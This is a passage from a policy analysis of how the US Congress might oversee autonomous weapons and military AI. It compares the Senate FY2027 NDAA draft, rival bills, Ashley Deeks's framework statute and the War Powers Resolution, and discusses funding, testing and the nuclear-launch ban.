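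The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists system requirements that are far more specific than the directive's general standard.

| Requirement | What it could achieve | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Someone follows what the weapon is doing | How many weapons may one operator supervise? |
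| A way to intervene or stop the weapon, and a fail-safe for manual control | An operator can call off a mistaken attack | Is a timer enough if an enemy jams the radio? |
| Monitoring data for the people in control | Operators can notice a problem | Will they have time to read it? |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Investigators can reconstruct an attack | What is the "logic" of a neural network? |
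| Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Officials find failures before a war does | Who runs the tests if the testing office shrinks? |
| A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Officials can spot patterns | Who outside the department can read it? |

The records would provide some of what investigators lacked in the food-warehouse example, such as a copy of the model. How much they explain depends on what "logic" means. A contractor can supply it if it means only the image, the score and the software version, but there may be no current system that can comply if it means a reason that a senator could assess.

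The repository may be the most useful part. If a drone locks on to an ambulance and its operator stops the attack, nobody dies, so journalists and legislators are unlikely to hear of it. But if ten commands each record one such near miss in the repository, someone can see that the software confuses ambulances with military trucks before the error kills anyone.

"Ultimate human responsibility" is a weaker protection than it sounds. It gives investigators a person to blame, and a commander who expects blame may be more careful, but he can be responsible for an attack he had no real chance to prevent. The draft also requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", so the department could change part of what the statute requires by changing its own policy.

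The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also orders a department-wide system for deploying agentic AI, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Congress was similarly cautious about setting limits itself in the previous year's NDAA, which is already law. According to LawAI, that act directed senior officials to form a committee to write policy on the risks of advanced AI.

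### The bar on launching nuclear weapons

The draft's one flat prohibition is on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A statute would be much harder to revoke than Biden's guidance or his pledge with Xi.

The ban limits what a president can delegate, but he can still order a nuclear attack on his own authority. Like the pledge with Xi, it also lets AI shape the information behind that order. The draft doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban in a separate bill on June 2.

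The ban's effect would depend on whose decisions it covers. If it covers only the president's, machines could replace the crews who carry out his order and who might refuse in a case of obvious error. Reading the ban to cover every step that starts a launch would keep those crews in place and better preserve the chance of an objection like Vasili Arkhipov's.

### Rival bills and an unfinished law

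The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Covering both would reduce the incentive to label an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Elissa Slotkin offered another proposal. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's draft is less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills.

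The House passed its own NDAA on July 22 by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would create a department-wide program to find, track and fix problems with AI from development through operation, which should cover decision-support software such as Maven. The bill also contains a framework for deploying AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported when the bill was in committee. MeriTalk's summaries mention no House version of the Senate's rules on human judgment. Incident tracking probably has the best chance of surviving negotiations because both chambers want it.

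The full Senate has never debated its committee's draft. On July 14 a motion to begin debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the Iran war and the bill's overall cost. Their opposition also delayed the AI rules their colleagues had written. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that in mid-November Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". The two chambers were still negotiating a final text at the end of the month (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

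The committees can write a compromise and send it directly to both chambers, as they have in other years when the Senate didn't pass its own version. If they don't finish by January 3, 2027, the bill dies with the current Congress. Democrats could then bring back stricter language, but Trump could veto it, as he did an NDAA in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto with Republican votes that may not be available now.

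### Deeks's framework statute

Ashley Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework statute, a law that sets general procedures for a whole field instead of ruling on each system. The law would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and require the executive branch to inform Congress about them. She takes the reporting rules from two existing laws.

The law on covert action requires a president to approve each action in writing, and his administration must normally tell the intelligence committees before it begins. A similar rule for high-risk AI would force a president or a senior official to sign the decision. It would be harder to blame the software later if a signed document showed that someone had accepted its known error rate.

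The other model is the report that the War Powers Resolution requires within 48 hours. That deadline suits events nobody could announce in advance, such as an unexpected attack by an autonomous system.

Neither model gives Congress a veto. Legislators who learn of a covert action can object in private, ask the president to reconsider or later refuse to fund it. Secrecy keeps them from objecting in public, but reports on ordinary military AI might not need as much of it. A committee could, for instance, publish a weapon's general error rate without revealing where the military uses it.

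The proposal also depends on who decides which systems are high-risk. If the department does, it can avoid the reports by giving a system a lower rating, just as presidents avoid the 60-day limit by denying that there are hostilities. Congress could reduce this problem by naming high-risk categories in the statute, such as any weapon that can kill people without an operator choosing the target. Some new systems would still fit none of the categories.

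### One drone under three sets of rules

Suppose a company builds a small aircraft that hunts mobile missile launchers. An officer draws a box on a map, sets a three-hour limit and launches the aircraft. Inside the box, it attacks anything it identifies as a launcher, without human approval. In a war, jamming cuts its radio link for most of each flight. On day 10, it mistakes a truck with a water-drilling rig for a launcher and kills two people.

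The table's last column assumes that Deeks's statute would count the aircraft as high-risk and would follow its two models closely.

| Stage | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft | Deeks's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Three senior officials must approve | The same kind of review, but required by law | Officials check it against the statute's restrictions |
| Before first use | Senior officials review it again, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | The testing office also checks it in realistic conditions | A president or senior official approves in writing, and committees learn of it |
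| During the flight | The aircraft must stay within its area and time | An operator must also have a way to stop it | The same, if the statute restricts the use |
| After the mistake | The department investigates | Investigators have records, and the failure goes into a repository | Congress also gets a report by day 12 |
| Who can stop further flights | Commanders, the secretary and the president | The same people | The same people, but Congress knows enough to press them |

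A 2024 law requires regular reports to Congress through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. But such a report could arrive long after the aircraft's first flight.

The jamming is the biggest problem for the Senate draft, because an operator at a base can't stop an aircraft that can't receive her signal. Lawyers could decide that the three-hour limit counts as a method of termination, but then the rule would be easy to meet and wouldn't protect the men on the truck. Or they could require a working radio link, which would ground the aircraft in the conditions that make autonomy useful.

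As with the underwater drones, Deeks's approach helps most if the report arrives early enough for a senator to ask how the aircraft distinguishes a drilling rig from a launcher. In all three columns, only people who work for the president can stop the flights, unless Congress passes a law or withholds money.

### How to fight, and whether to fight

A president could obey the directive, the Senate draft and all the rival bills and still start a war, because these rules cover how weapons behave and who tests or watches them but don't limit the decision to attack. Some may even make that decision easier. If testing halves the number of civilians a weapon kills, critics have less to object to, though the testing would still be worth it for the civilians it spared.

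These laws can restrain the president indirectly. A failed test might delay a weapon he was counting on, although he would usually have bombers or cruise missiles as well. Records give a committee evidence that a campaign is going badly. A statute also makes it a little safer for officers to speak candidly. An officer who won't approve an untested weapon can say the law forbids it, and if Hegseth removes her, her successor is bound by the same law. Susan Collins similarly cited the 60-day limit when she turned against the Iran war.

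If Congress banned a use of AI, an AI company's contract for "any lawful use" would no longer allow it, and the limit wouldn't depend on one company's willingness to lose business.

Congress could restrain a president more directly by amending the War Powers Resolution to count strikes by uncrewed weapons as hostilities. The Senate committee that handled Libya in 2011 approved similar wording for that operation. A general rule like this would have weakened the administration's argument that the boat strikes faced no deadline. A president could still finish a short campaign before the deadline or ignore it, as Trump did with Iran. But the change would at least put to Congress the question of whether to keep fighting, which no rule on human judgment does.

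### Money, a new command and the testing office

Congress has more control over which autonomous weapons exist than over when a president uses them. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in fiscal 2027. It put the money in a separate $350 billion package that Republicans could pass through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster. Neither defense policy bill includes that package.

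Republican appropriators in the Senate moved some of the package into the regular spending bill. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, their bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the department's working group on autonomous weapons. The categories don't match exactly, but that is about 12 percent of what the administration wanted for drones alone. Once Democrats control both chambers in January, Trump will need Democratic votes to get the rest.

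Cutting funding for autonomous weapons would probably leave a president with fewer of them in 2028 or 2029, but it would do little to limit a war in early 2027, which he might fight with crewed aircraft anyway. Congress could restrain him more by attaching conditions to the same money, such as paying for a weapon only after independent testers have reported on it. The Senate draft already uses a mild form of this pressure. It restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

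On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. The target date for a first working version is October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo. Under the memo, officials are to consult Congress by the end of December and give Trump their choice of commander by January 7 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't pass the legislation officials want, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

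Vincent seems to overstate the law in reporting that such a command needs a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that existing law lets a president create one and notify Congress within 60 days, and Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. Hegseth probably does need legislation for the special budget and purchasing powers he wants. The Senate, which Democrats will control by then, must also confirm the commander. They could use the hearing to ask the nominee what level of human judgment he considers appropriate, and delay his confirmation until he answers.

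The Senate draft would create a similar command, but the House bill would not. The command would have authority over operational testing, so the people responsible for spreading autonomous weapons would also help judge whether they work. The department's responsible AI division faces a similar conflict.

Independent testing therefore matters more. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would give it new duties on autonomous weapons. If Congress adopts both, the office would have to test fewer systems, test them less thoroughly or rely on data from the military services and companies that want them approved. Congress can prevent this by rejecting the cut.

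### China and the cost of delay

Trump's June memorandum accuses American competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true of China, strict American rules could leave US forces slower in a war over Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The war in Ukraine shows why they worry about falling behind. Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties there, by one estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

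The argument is convincing against rules that require a person to act during a fight. If a missile is eight seconds from a ship and an officer needs ten seconds to approve an interceptor, the approval comes too late to save the ship. The argument is also convincing against a rule that grounds every aircraft whose radio an enemy can jam. But the current directive exempts supervised missile defenses and allows waivers, so it isn't clear how much it slows anyone down in combat.

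Testing and record-keeping are different because they mostly take place before a fight or without interrupting one, but they can still delay a weapon's arrival. Suppose the military could either field 1,000 drones now, of which 400 would hit their intended targets, or spend six months on tests and repairs and then field 1,000, of which 700 would. Waiting would gain 300 hits if war came after the six months, but would leave the military with no drones if it came sooner. On these made-up numbers, waiting is better as long as the chance of war within the six months is below about 43 percent. Counting the civilians whom the untested drones might kill would strengthen the case for waiting.

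The military can also avoid the choice by fielding some drones while it tests them. Hegseth's September memo on weapons against drones allows interim, time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The same approach could work for autonomous weapons if each approval covered a limited use, such as attacking ships far from civilian traffic, and expired unless independent testers renewed it. Someone would have to enforce the expiry date during a war, when commanders would least want to give up the weapon.
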